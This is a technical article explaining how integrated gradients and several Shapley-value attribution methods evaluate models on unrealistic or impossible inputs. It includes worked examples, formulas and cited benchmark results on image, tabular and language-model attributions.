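# Unrealistic inputs in feature attribution: integrated gradients, baseline Shapley and conditional-expectation Shapley

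## Which inputs do attribution methods give to a model?

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries of a medical record, and returns a number, such as a risk, a price or a class score. An attribution method divides the difference between that number and a reference value among the features. For example, if a bank's model scores a loan application below the reference value, the method might attribute most of the shortfall to the applicant's low income and none of it to their age.

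*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG) for neural networks. Other attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The best-known software for these methods is the SHAP package. Both IG and the Shapley methods compute attributions by running the model on inputs other than the one whose prediction they explain, and many of these inputs are unlike anything in the data. Training does little to determine the model's outputs on them, so an explanation that uses those outputs can reflect accidents of how the model extrapolates.

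### Why a missing feature needs a replacement

In a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, attributing $\beta_i x_i$ to feature $i$ implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, although the formula contains no second input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points this out and notes that what zero represents is often an arbitrary result of how the data are encoded. The paper gives the example of a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets an attribution of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if the data code men as 1.

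In a tree ensemble or a neural network, no single parameter belongs to a feature, so the obvious way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it and see how the output changes. But a model that takes $d$ numbers needs all $d$ of them to return an output. Some researchers have trained a new model for every subset of the features, but Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to treat the outputs of those other models as an explanation of the original one. The remaining option is to replace the missing value, and attribution methods differ mainly in what they replace it with.

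In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call the input whose prediction is to be explained the explicand, written $x$. A baseline, written $x'$, is a reference input to compare with the explicand. An attribution assigns each feature a number, its share of the difference between $f(x)$ and a reference value, which may be $f(x')$ or an average output.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame by imagining the outcome without the supposed cause. For object recognition, they use an all-black image as the baseline, on which the network's score is close to zero. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with zeros.

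A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as known and held at their explicand values. The term comes from game theory, as does the value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition. In the standard example, $S$ is the set of employees who come to work on a given day and $v(S)$ is the company's profit that day. For a model, $v(S)$ should be something like the output when only the features in $S$ are known. A model does not define such a function, so anyone who wants Shapley values has to choose one.

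Once $v$ is in place, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front looks arbitrary, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, give it a plain reading. Put the features in a random order and add them one at a time. The fraction is the probability that the features before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. (There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders altogether.) The Shapley value is therefore the average change in $v$ at the moment when feature $i$ arrives, over all possible orders.

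With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

and the same for $\phi_2$ with the indices swapped. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, which is already more than a million at $d=20$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about that point; beyond it, general-purpose software samples orders or coalitions. Every coalition it visits requires at least one run of the model on an input that the method has had to construct.

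Shapley proved that, for a given value function $v$, his formula is the only one with a short list of attractive properties. The theorem doesn't determine which $v$ to use, and Sundararajan and Najmi observe that researchers have used many different value functions, which produce very different Shapley values for the same prediction. So the theorem, which people often cite as a reason to trust Shapley explanations, supports them less than it seems to.

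### Four methods and their inputs

Integrated gradients does without coalitions. It needs a model with a derivative, which rules out tree ensembles, and it defines

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone moves slightly. IG averages this rate along the straight line from the baseline to the explicand and multiplies the average by the total change in feature $i$. The model therefore receives the interpolated inputs $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. At $\alpha=0.3$, every feature is 30 per cent of the way from its baseline value to its value in the explicand. If the explicand is a photograph and the baseline is black, these inputs are dimmed copies of the photograph.

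A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was more nonlinear. They advise checking that the attributions add up to nearly $f(x)-f(x')$ and using more points if they do not.

Attributions depend on the baseline even when the model and the explicand stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the explicand (1, 1). The line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where both partial derivatives equal $\alpha$, so each feature gets $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=1/2$. Only the second feature changes along the line from the baseline (1, 0), so the attributions are (0, 1). Both answers are correct. The first divides up $f(1,1)-f(0,0)$ and the second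 divides up $f(1,1)-f(1,0)$, and both differences happen to equal 1.

Baseline Shapley uses the same two ingredients, an explicand and a single baseline, with the value function

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

The notation means that the features in $S$ take their explicand values and all the others take their baseline values. For a photograph and a black baseline, the mixed input is the photograph with some pixels, usually scattered ones, blacked out. Sundararajan and Najmi expect baseline Shapley to produce more unrealistic inputs than IG does. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, had already speculated that mixtures very different from the training data could cause artifacts in the attributions.

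The baseline and the explicand are opposite corners of a box in feature space. IG follows the diagonal between them, while baseline Shapley follows the edges, changing one feature at a time, and averages over all the routes. Splitting each feature's change into many small steps and treating every step as a separate player concentrates the routes around the diagonal. For a smooth model, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps then approaches that feature's IG attribution as the steps get smaller.

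Marginal Shapley replaces the fixed baseline with a random data point $X'$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[f(x_S;\,X'_{N\setminus S})\bigr].$$

This is the same as computing baseline Shapley once for every data point and averaging the results. The inputs are still mixed, but they now combine the explicand with many real cases. The attributions depend on which cases are used. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a neural network's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex received much of the attribution when the baselines came from the general population, but when the baselines were other older men, sex received none and physical activity received much more.

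Marginal Shapley is also called random-baseline or interventional Shapley, among other names. *Interventional* means that one sets some of the model's inputs by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes marginal Shapley's value function as the most common one. The widely used programs KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute this version, according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025).

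Marginal Shapley takes all the absent features from the same data point, which preserves the relations among them. A variant draws each absent feature separately, which destroys those relations as well. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change the total attribution. If the data are (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) half the time, and $f=x_1x_2$, the average output is 0.5. Drawing the two features independently lowers it to 0.25, because half of the draws are then (0, 1) or (1, 0), which never occur in the data. For the explicand (1, 1), the total to divide between the features therefore grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

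Conditional-expectation Shapley draws its replacements only from data that agree with the explicand on the known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose a patient's weight is in the coalition and body mass index (BMI) is not. Marginal Shapley inserts the BMI of anybody in the data. Conditional-expectation Shapley, also called observational or on-manifold Shapley, inserts only BMIs found among people of that weight, but the averages it needs are hard to estimate from a finite data set. The two methods coincide when all features are independent, because the known features then carry no information about the rest. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional expectation but used the marginal one as an approximation, which explains some of the confusion over what a "SHAP value" is.

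Comparisons of these methods often refer to two properties, efficiency and dummy. Efficiency (called completeness for IG) means that the attributions sum to the difference being explained, which is $f(x)-f(x')$ for IG and baseline Shapley and $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ for the marginal and conditional versions. The dummy property means that a feature gets zero attribution if it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have.

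All four methods are efficient, and only conditional-expectation Shapley lacks the dummy property. This is consistent with the dummy condition in Shapley's theorem because, as Chen and colleagues (2022) explain, that condition concerns players who never change $v$. In conditional-expectation Shapley, $v$ depends on the data as well as on the model, so a feature that never changes $f$ may still change $v$.

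### What makes an input unrealistic

Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, almost every image made by choosing pixels at random is noise. The region where real data occur is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is called an off-manifold input. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) introduced the use of these terms for Shapley values and argues for giving the model only inputs on the manifold.

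Unrealistic inputs are a concern because training fits a model only to examples from the data distribution. Two models can give the same outputs on all of those examples and different outputs everywhere else. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that matches the true function wherever data occur but departs from it elsewhere. The model's Shapley values can still differ drastically from those of the true function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that happens to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog". Its handling of black pixels could then strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

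"Unrealistic" covers several situations, though, and they do not call for the same response.

Some of the inputs that attribution methods give to a model are impossible. BMI is weight divided by height squared, so a record that combines one patient's height and weight with another patient's BMI is inconsistent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that marginal sampling frequently yields combinations "that could never occur in reality". A single baseline can also be impossible. The average of a 0/1 gender variable matches no patient in the data, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their all-zero text baseline is not a valid input to the network. An impossible input has no correct output to compare with the model's output.

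Other inputs are possible but very rare. An adult could be two metres tall and weigh 45 kilograms, and anyone can take a completely black photograph by leaving the lens cap on. Such inputs have correct outputs, and the model may produce them, but it had few or no such examples to learn from, and probably nobody has checked.

An input can be common in the world but missing from a particular model's training data. For example, a hospital might train a model on adults and then apply it to children, whose records are realistic but unlike those used in training. Realistic replacement values don't solve this problem, because an average over real children's records is still an average over inputs the model wasn't fitted to. Training data can also include unrealistic inputs. If a developer trains an image model on pictures with parts blanked out, such pictures are typical of its training data even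 though no camera would produce them.

### An example with two identical features

Suppose two features are always equal, like the readings of two perfect thermometers in the same room, and their common value is uniform on [0, 1]. All data then lie on the diagonal of the unit square, and every other point of the square is impossible. The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ ignores the second feature. The explicand is (1, 1), and methods that need a baseline use (0, 0).

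Integrated gradients uses the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. At each of them the partial derivative is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=(1-0)\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=1,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=(1-0)\int_0^1 0\,d\alpha=0.$$

Every interpolated input lies on the diagonal, so the model receives only realistic inputs. This is because the baseline and the explicand happen to lie on the diagonal and the manifold between them is straight. The attributions still depend on how the model behaves off the diagonal, because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ measures how the output changes when the first feature changes and the second stays fixed, which moves the input off the diagonal.

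For the three Shapley methods, everything follows from the values of the four coalitions:

| Method | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | $f(0,0)=0$ | $f(1,0)=1$ | $f(0,1)=0$ | $f(1,1)=1$ |
| Marginal Shapley | $\mathbb{E}[X_1]=1/2$ | $1$ | $\mathbb{E}[X_1]=1/2$ | $1$ |
| Conditional-expectation Shapley | $\mathbb{E}[X_1]=1/2$ | $1$ | $\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=1]=1$ | $1$ |

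Baseline Shapley gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

Two of the four inputs that baseline Shapley gives to the model, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are impossible. Its attributions equal those of IG here because the model is linear, but the two methods disagree in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (1, 3). IG assigns the whole change to $x_1$ because it is the smaller feature all along the line between them, while baseline Shapley averages over orders and gives each feature 1/2. They say that which result is preferable is somewhat subjective.

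Marginal Shapley, back in the thermometer example, gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

The first feature gets half as much as it did under baseline Shapley only because the reference value is now the average output, 1/2, instead of 0. To find $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, the method runs the model on inputs of the form $(1,u)$ and $(u,1)$, with $u$ taken from a random data point, and almost all of these inputs are impossible. They don't distort the attributions here because $f=x_1$ everywhere in the square, but a model trained only on data from the diagonal is not guaranteed to equal $x_1$ elsewhere.

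Conditional-expectation Shapley differs from marginal Shapley in a single entry of the table. When $X_2=1$, the only possible data point is (1, 1), so the second feature alone pins the output down and $v(\{2\})=1$. Hence

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

The feature added first raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a credit of 1/4. All the inputs used here have the form $(u,u)$, so the model never receives an impossible one. But the second feature, which the model ignores, now gets as much credit as the first. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) analyzes the same model with binary features. At (1, 1), its formulas also give the ignored feature 1/4 with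 conditional expectations and 0 with marginal ones. The paper considers this credit a mistake, but defenders of the conditional version disagree.

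## What does integrated gradients measure between the baseline and the input?

Integrated gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained, and measures how much each feature's movement contributes to the change in the model's output. The inputs along this line need not be realistic.

### The computation

For an image classifier and a chosen number of steps $m$, a program forms the images $x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')$ for $k=1,\dots,m$, the last of which is the explicand. It runs the network on each image and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. For each pixel $i$, it then averages the $m$ derivatives and multiplies the average by $x_i-x_i'$.

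One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel, so the number of passes depends on $m$ and not on the size of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that baseline Shapley needs 10,000 runs of the network to follow a single order of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image.

They also give a one-feature example that shows why the gradient at the explicand isn't enough. The function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At the explicand $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. With the baseline 0 and five steps, IG uses the inputs 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The derivatives there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying by $x-x'=2$ gives 0.8, but the output rose by 1, so five steps are too few. Twenty-five steps give 0.96, and the exact integral is 1.

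### Why the attributions add up

Let $g(\alpha)=f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term on the right is one feature's contribution to the slope at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns these terms into the IG attributions and the left side into $g(1)-g(0) = f(x)-f(x')$. The equality of the two sides is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a line.

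The sum of the attributions depends only on the model's outputs at the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the same argument works for any smooth path between the two. The attributions therefore add up correctly whether the images along the path are realistic or look like noise, and passing a completeness check is evidence only that the number of steps, $m$, was large enough.

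How the total is divided among the features depends on the model's behavior between the two ends of the path. For example, adding the term $c\,x_1(1-x_2)$ to any model of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), doesn't change the output at either end, because the term is zero there. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the path, the term's derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $c(1-\alpha)$ and $-c\alpha$, which integrate to $c/2$ and $-c/2$. With $c=10$, the first feature's attribution rises by 5 and the second's falls by 5, so the total stays the same. Training data that contain cases like the two ends but none in between cannot rule out such a term.

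In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) showed on three image networks that attributions to individual pixels can be wrong even when their total is correct. They computed IG along closed loops, from an image through two random points and back. Completeness forces the attributions to sum to zero over all pixels. They argue that each pixel should also get zero, since every loop has a reverse that cancels it. Over 200 ImageNet images with 50 loops each, the errors for individual pixels were small but nonzero for all three networks.

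### What the interpolated inputs look like

With a black baseline, integrated gradients evaluates the model on dimmed copies of the image. These are probably the mildest case of unrealistic inputs, since dim photographs exist and some developers vary the brightness of their training images.

Other image baselines produce stranger interpolated images. With a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline, the images gradually come into focus. With random noise, the static gradually clears. With a second photograph, the images are double exposures. Halfway between a goldfinch and a killer whale, both animals appear half transparent in the same frame, and the blend isn't a real photograph even though both endpoints are. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that interpolated images lie outside the training distribution unless one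 makes an odd assumption of convexity, which here would mean that every blend of two natural images is also a natural image.

For categorical data, the interpolated inputs contain fractions of a category. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The network's input gives each atom's type as a one-hot encoding (a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else), and their baseline is all zeros. At $\alpha=0.3$, a carbon atom therefore has 0.3 in the carbon position and 0 in the others, and its bonds are also scaled to 0.3. If they had used another molecule as the baseline, an atom could have been encoded as 0.7 oxygen and 0.3 carbon.

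Although these inputs are impossible, their attributions helped the researchers find a defect in the network. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions even though they had different neighbours, which made the researchers suspicious. They then found that the network's architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

In text, IG works on the embeddings. With an all-zero baseline, each token's vector at $\alpha=0.3$ keeps its direction but has 30 per cent of its length. The shortened vector will almost never match one of the finitely many vectors in the vocabulary. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero baseline by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. That makes a short vector reasonable for a single word, but a sentence in which every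 vector is very short is still very unlike the training text.

Unrealistic inputs can cause a bad attribution, but so can a baseline that doesn't suit the question or an output that stops changing early on the path. People often confuse these problems, although each can occur without the others. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the baseline and off-manifold inputs as separate failure modes.

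### A badly chosen baseline

The last step of IG multiplies by $x_i-x_i'$, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, and a model that correctly predicts high risk. If the baseline is all zeros, IG attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar. A perfect model or more realistic inputs along the path would not fix this, because the mistake is in comparing the patient with somebody who has the same lethal blood sugar.

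The same thing happens in images. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution, even if the network relies on them. If the baseline is another constant colour, parts of the image in that colour get no attribution instead.

A low class score doesn't make a baseline suitable either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but they also want it to carry no signal, like a black image or pure noise. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the altered microscope.

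Sturmfels and colleagues went through several alternatives on Inception V4, an image network, and found a drawback in nearly every one:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its own. No pixel then matches its baseline value, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way that people find natural. Pixels that resemble their neighbours change little under blurring, however, so they may get too little attribution.
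- A random-noise image will match some pixels by chance, and those pixels get almost nothing. Averaging over many noise images mostly removes this accident.
- Images from the training data, again averaged over many draws, are the most realistic baselines. This variant of IG has the name expected gradients. It needs more samples to converge, and its paths consist of double exposures.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images but did not name a best one. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions and recorded how far the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the result depends partly on how closely the test resembles the baseline. When they instead removed a box around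 the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise.

Later results did not settle which baseline is better. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well attributions agreed with regions marked by human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. A network may rely on something outside the marked region, so this score measures agreement with people and not necessarily with the model. For IG on an ImageNet network, a black baseline scored 0.655 and the average over two random baselines scored 0.689. On retinal scans, the black baseline scored higher, at 0.833 compared with 0.791 for random. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

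### Saturation

An output saturates when it stops responding to further changes in the input, as $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ does beyond $x=1$. IG handles saturation at the explicand by including gradients from the steep part of the path. But it also includes gradients from the flat part, which can be most of the path in image networks. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted Inception V4's output for the correct class and found that it rose at small values of $\alpha$ and then barely changed.

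Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the gradients on such a stretch. For one photograph, the slope of the output along the path was close to zero from $\alpha=0.3$ to $\alpha=1$, while the gradients remained large. This is possible because $g'(\alpha)$ is a sum, and its large terms can cancel. Suppose two pixels go from 0 to 1, and on the flat stretch the derivative is 5 for one and −5 for the other. The output doesn't change, since $5-5=0$. But over that 0.7 of the path, IG adds $0.7\times5=3.5$ to the first pixel's attribution and subtracts 3.5 from the second's. If the class score rose by only 1 in total, these two contributions will dominate the map.

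Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at different values of $\alpha$ and found that they tend to point in similar directions, so each pixel's contributions accumulate instead of changing sign from step to step and averaging out. The class score changes little along the path itself, but they suggest that close to every image on it there are others with a much higher or much lower score.

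They call the result noise, and in pictures it looks like noise, speckled over background unrelated to the predicted class. The word is a little misleading, because the model does respond if one of the two pixels changes without the other. But the large values don't explain how the score got from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, because the score was constant on the flat stretch.

None of this requires unrealistic inputs. With a black baseline, the images between $\alpha=0.3$ and $\alpha=1$ are the brightest and look the most like the original photograph, but the output changes among the dark ones. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) show an image whose class score rises from 0 to 7.2 before $\alpha$ reaches 0.2. They call this part of the path the decision region and find that gradients from it produce much cleaner maps.

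Walker and colleagues keep the straight line but weight each gradient by the slope $g'(\alpha)$, so flat stretches contribute almost nothing. An earlier method, Left-IG, stops once the output has reached 90 per cent of its final value, so its attributions add up to roughly 90 per cent of the difference in output between the baseline and the input. Walker and colleagues state that their method preserves completeness, but its attributions sum to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$. In the one-feature example above, this equals 2, although the output rises by 1.

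Both methods also shift the weight toward the darkest images, which are the least like the training data. Reducing the noise from saturation can therefore make an explanation more dependent on unrealistic inputs.

### Token attributions in language models

The clearest recent evidence against the straight path comes from language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared IG, using an all-zero baseline and 20 steps, with simpler gradient methods on six small open models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. The models had to predict the last word of each of 1,000 narrative passages from the LAMBADA dataset and 1,000 English translations from the German–English dataset IWSLT2017.

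Each method's score was the change in the log-probability of the correct word when the 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attributions were replaced. A more negative score means that the prediction depended more on the tokens the method had picked out. The main test used zero vectors as replacements. A second test used the embedding of a padding token, which normally fills empty space in a batch of texts.

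The most informative comparison is with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the explicand. With a zero baseline, it equals IG with a single step at $\alpha=1$, so any difference between the two comes from the rest of the path. Each cell below gives the IG score, then the Input × Gradient score.

| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | IWSLT2017, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | IWSLT2017, padding |
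|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 / −1.28 | −1.04 / −1.04 | −1.36 / −1.61 | −1.27 / −1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 / −1.12 | −0.61 / −0.77 | −0.77 / −1.32 | −0.70 / −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 / −1.72 | −1.36 / −1.35 | −2.06 / −2.06 | −2.08 / −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.39 | −1.12 / −1.11 | −1.80 / −1.81 | −1.80 / −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 / −1.56 | −0.87 / −1.36 | −0.81 / −0.80 | −1.02 / −1.03 |
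| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 / −1.70 | −1.34 / −1.17 | −0.51 / −0.51 | −0.42 / −0.43 |

With zero vectors as replacements, the path made the attributions worse in six of the twelve cases, made no real difference in five, and improved them in one. With the padding token, IG was clearly worse only on the two LLaMA models. Its large deficit on Gemma-3 1B disappeared, but every gradient method scored about the same there, so the test could hardly separate them. Liu and colleagues conclude that IG performs poorly for language models. Their results support this for LLaMA, but for Qwen they show only that IG used 20 times the computation without improving the attributions.

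Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the path leaves the data manifold. They examined one sentence in which the model predicts the word "liberal". The gradient at the explicand highlighted the token "Columbia", but IG gave most of its attribution to the earliest tokens. At $\alpha\approx0.01$, where the input is almost entirely zeros, the gradients were large and concentrated at the start of the sentence. Liu and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, which are these models' tendency to attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever they are. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the highest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and".

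This is a plausible account of that sentence, but it is weak evidence about the benchmark. The benchmark's smallest step was $\alpha=0.05$, so it never used inputs as close to zero as the ones with the worst gradients. All six models received shrunken embeddings that match no token, yet the two Qwen models lost nothing, so unrealistic inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Attention sinks also occur on ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues blame them for the high influence of early tokens in a forecasting example that used no path. The coarse sum could also contribute, since 20 steps is far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for their translation network. A more direct test would rerun the LLaMA benchmark with several hundred steps, once over the full path and once over only the half nearest the explicand, and check whether the deficit disappears in the second run.

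## What are the mixed inputs that Shapley methods create?

Baseline Shapley and marginal Shapley don't interpolate between feature values, so each value in a mixed input is as realistic as the record it came from, though the combination of values may be unrealistic.

### From a coalition to an input

Suppose a model takes a patient's age, systolic blood pressure (the highest pressure during a heartbeat) and diastolic blood pressure (the lowest). The explicand is a 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 95/60, and the baseline is a real 70-year-old with 150/100. Baseline Shapley turns the eight coalitions into these inputs:

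| Coalition | Age | Systolic | Diastolic | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 150 | 100 | baseline |
| age | 30 | 150 | 100 | mixed |
| systolic | 70 | 95 | 100 | mixed, impossible |
| diastolic | 70 | 150 | 60 | mixed |
| age, systolic | 30 | 95 | 100 | mixed, impossible |
| age, diastolic | 30 | 150 | 60 | mixed |
| systolic, diastolic | 70 | 95 | 60 | mixed |
| all | 30 | 95 | 60 | explicand |

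A single order of the features uses four of these inputs. If age comes first, then systolic, then diastolic pressure, the input changes from (70, 150, 100) to (30, 150, 100), then to (30, 95, 100) and finally to (30, 95, 60). Nobody has a blood pressure of 95/100, because the highest pressure in a heartbeat cannot be below the lowest. Half of all orders put systolic before diastolic, and each of them includes such a patient. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) lists this combination among the impossible patients that attribution methods can create.

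For the coalition that contains only systolic pressure, marginal Shapley keeps systolic pressure at 95 and copies age and diastolic pressure from one patient after another. The combination is possible if the patient's diastolic pressure is 80 but impossible if it is 100. The value $v(S)$ averages over both kinds of input, so it doesn't show how many were impossible.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* illustrates the procedure with an image of a handwritten digit. The pixels in the coalition come from that image, and the rest come from a randomly chosen image. The paper calls the results splices.

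### Why a real baseline is not enough

A quarter of the inputs are impossible, even though both patients in the table are real. The two blood pressures in each patient's record follow a rule, but a mixed input can break it by taking one pressure from each patient.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, which list marital status and family relationship as separate features. If the explicand has never married and the baseline is a husband, one of the mixed inputs is a husband who has never married. Mase and colleagues give the example of people who finished high school before they were born. They also describe two binary features, one for whether a person has children and one for whether the first child is male. Mixing a childless person, (0, 0), with the parent of a first-born son, (1, 1), gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) describes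 the parent of a first-born daughter, but (0, 1) describes a childless person with a son.

Developers can introduce such rules by calculating new features from old ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model with two normally distributed features and a third that is their product, $x_3=x_1x_2$. To find $v(\{1,2\})$, marginal Shapley keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and copies $x_3$ from another record, where the product is almost certainly different. If the explicand is (1, 2, 2) and the other record is (−1, 0.5, −0.5), the model receives (1, 2, −0.5), in which $x_3$ is not the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

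*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes the general case in which $k$ hidden variables generate $d$ features with very little noise. The features then satisfy $d-k$ equations, which spliced inputs usually break. According to the paper, splicing is justified only when all the features are independent.

Many mixtures are implausible but break no strict rule. Mase and colleagues plotted real pairs of hip and waist sizes alongside pairs made by shuffling one measurement among the people in the data. Some of the shuffled pairs are unlikely for any human body. No sharp border separates these from the real pairs, and Mase and colleagues point out that no method can determine exactly where a data distribution ends.

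*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* uses synthetic data to show that mixing can itself produce unusual records. In 99 per cent of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the first five features gave readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. But during the explanation of one outlier, the detector also flagged mixed inputs that contained none of that outlier's five odd readings, because these inputs combined readings near 0 with readings near 1.

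### How much of a Shapley value rests on mixtures

If the explicand and the baseline differ in every feature, all but two of the $2^d$ coalitions produce mixtures. Sundararajan and Najmi use a diabetes data set with ten features and 442 patients. Calculating marginal Shapley exactly for one patient, with the other 441 as baselines, could require up to $441\times(2^{10}-2)=450{,}702$ mixed inputs. The actual number is lower because some patients share feature values, such as sex.

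These counts don't show how much the mixtures matter, since the Shapley formula weights coalitions unequally. For a given feature $i$, there are $\binom{d-1}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$ that don't contain it, and their total weight is

$$\binom{d-1}{s}\,\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}=\frac1d.$$

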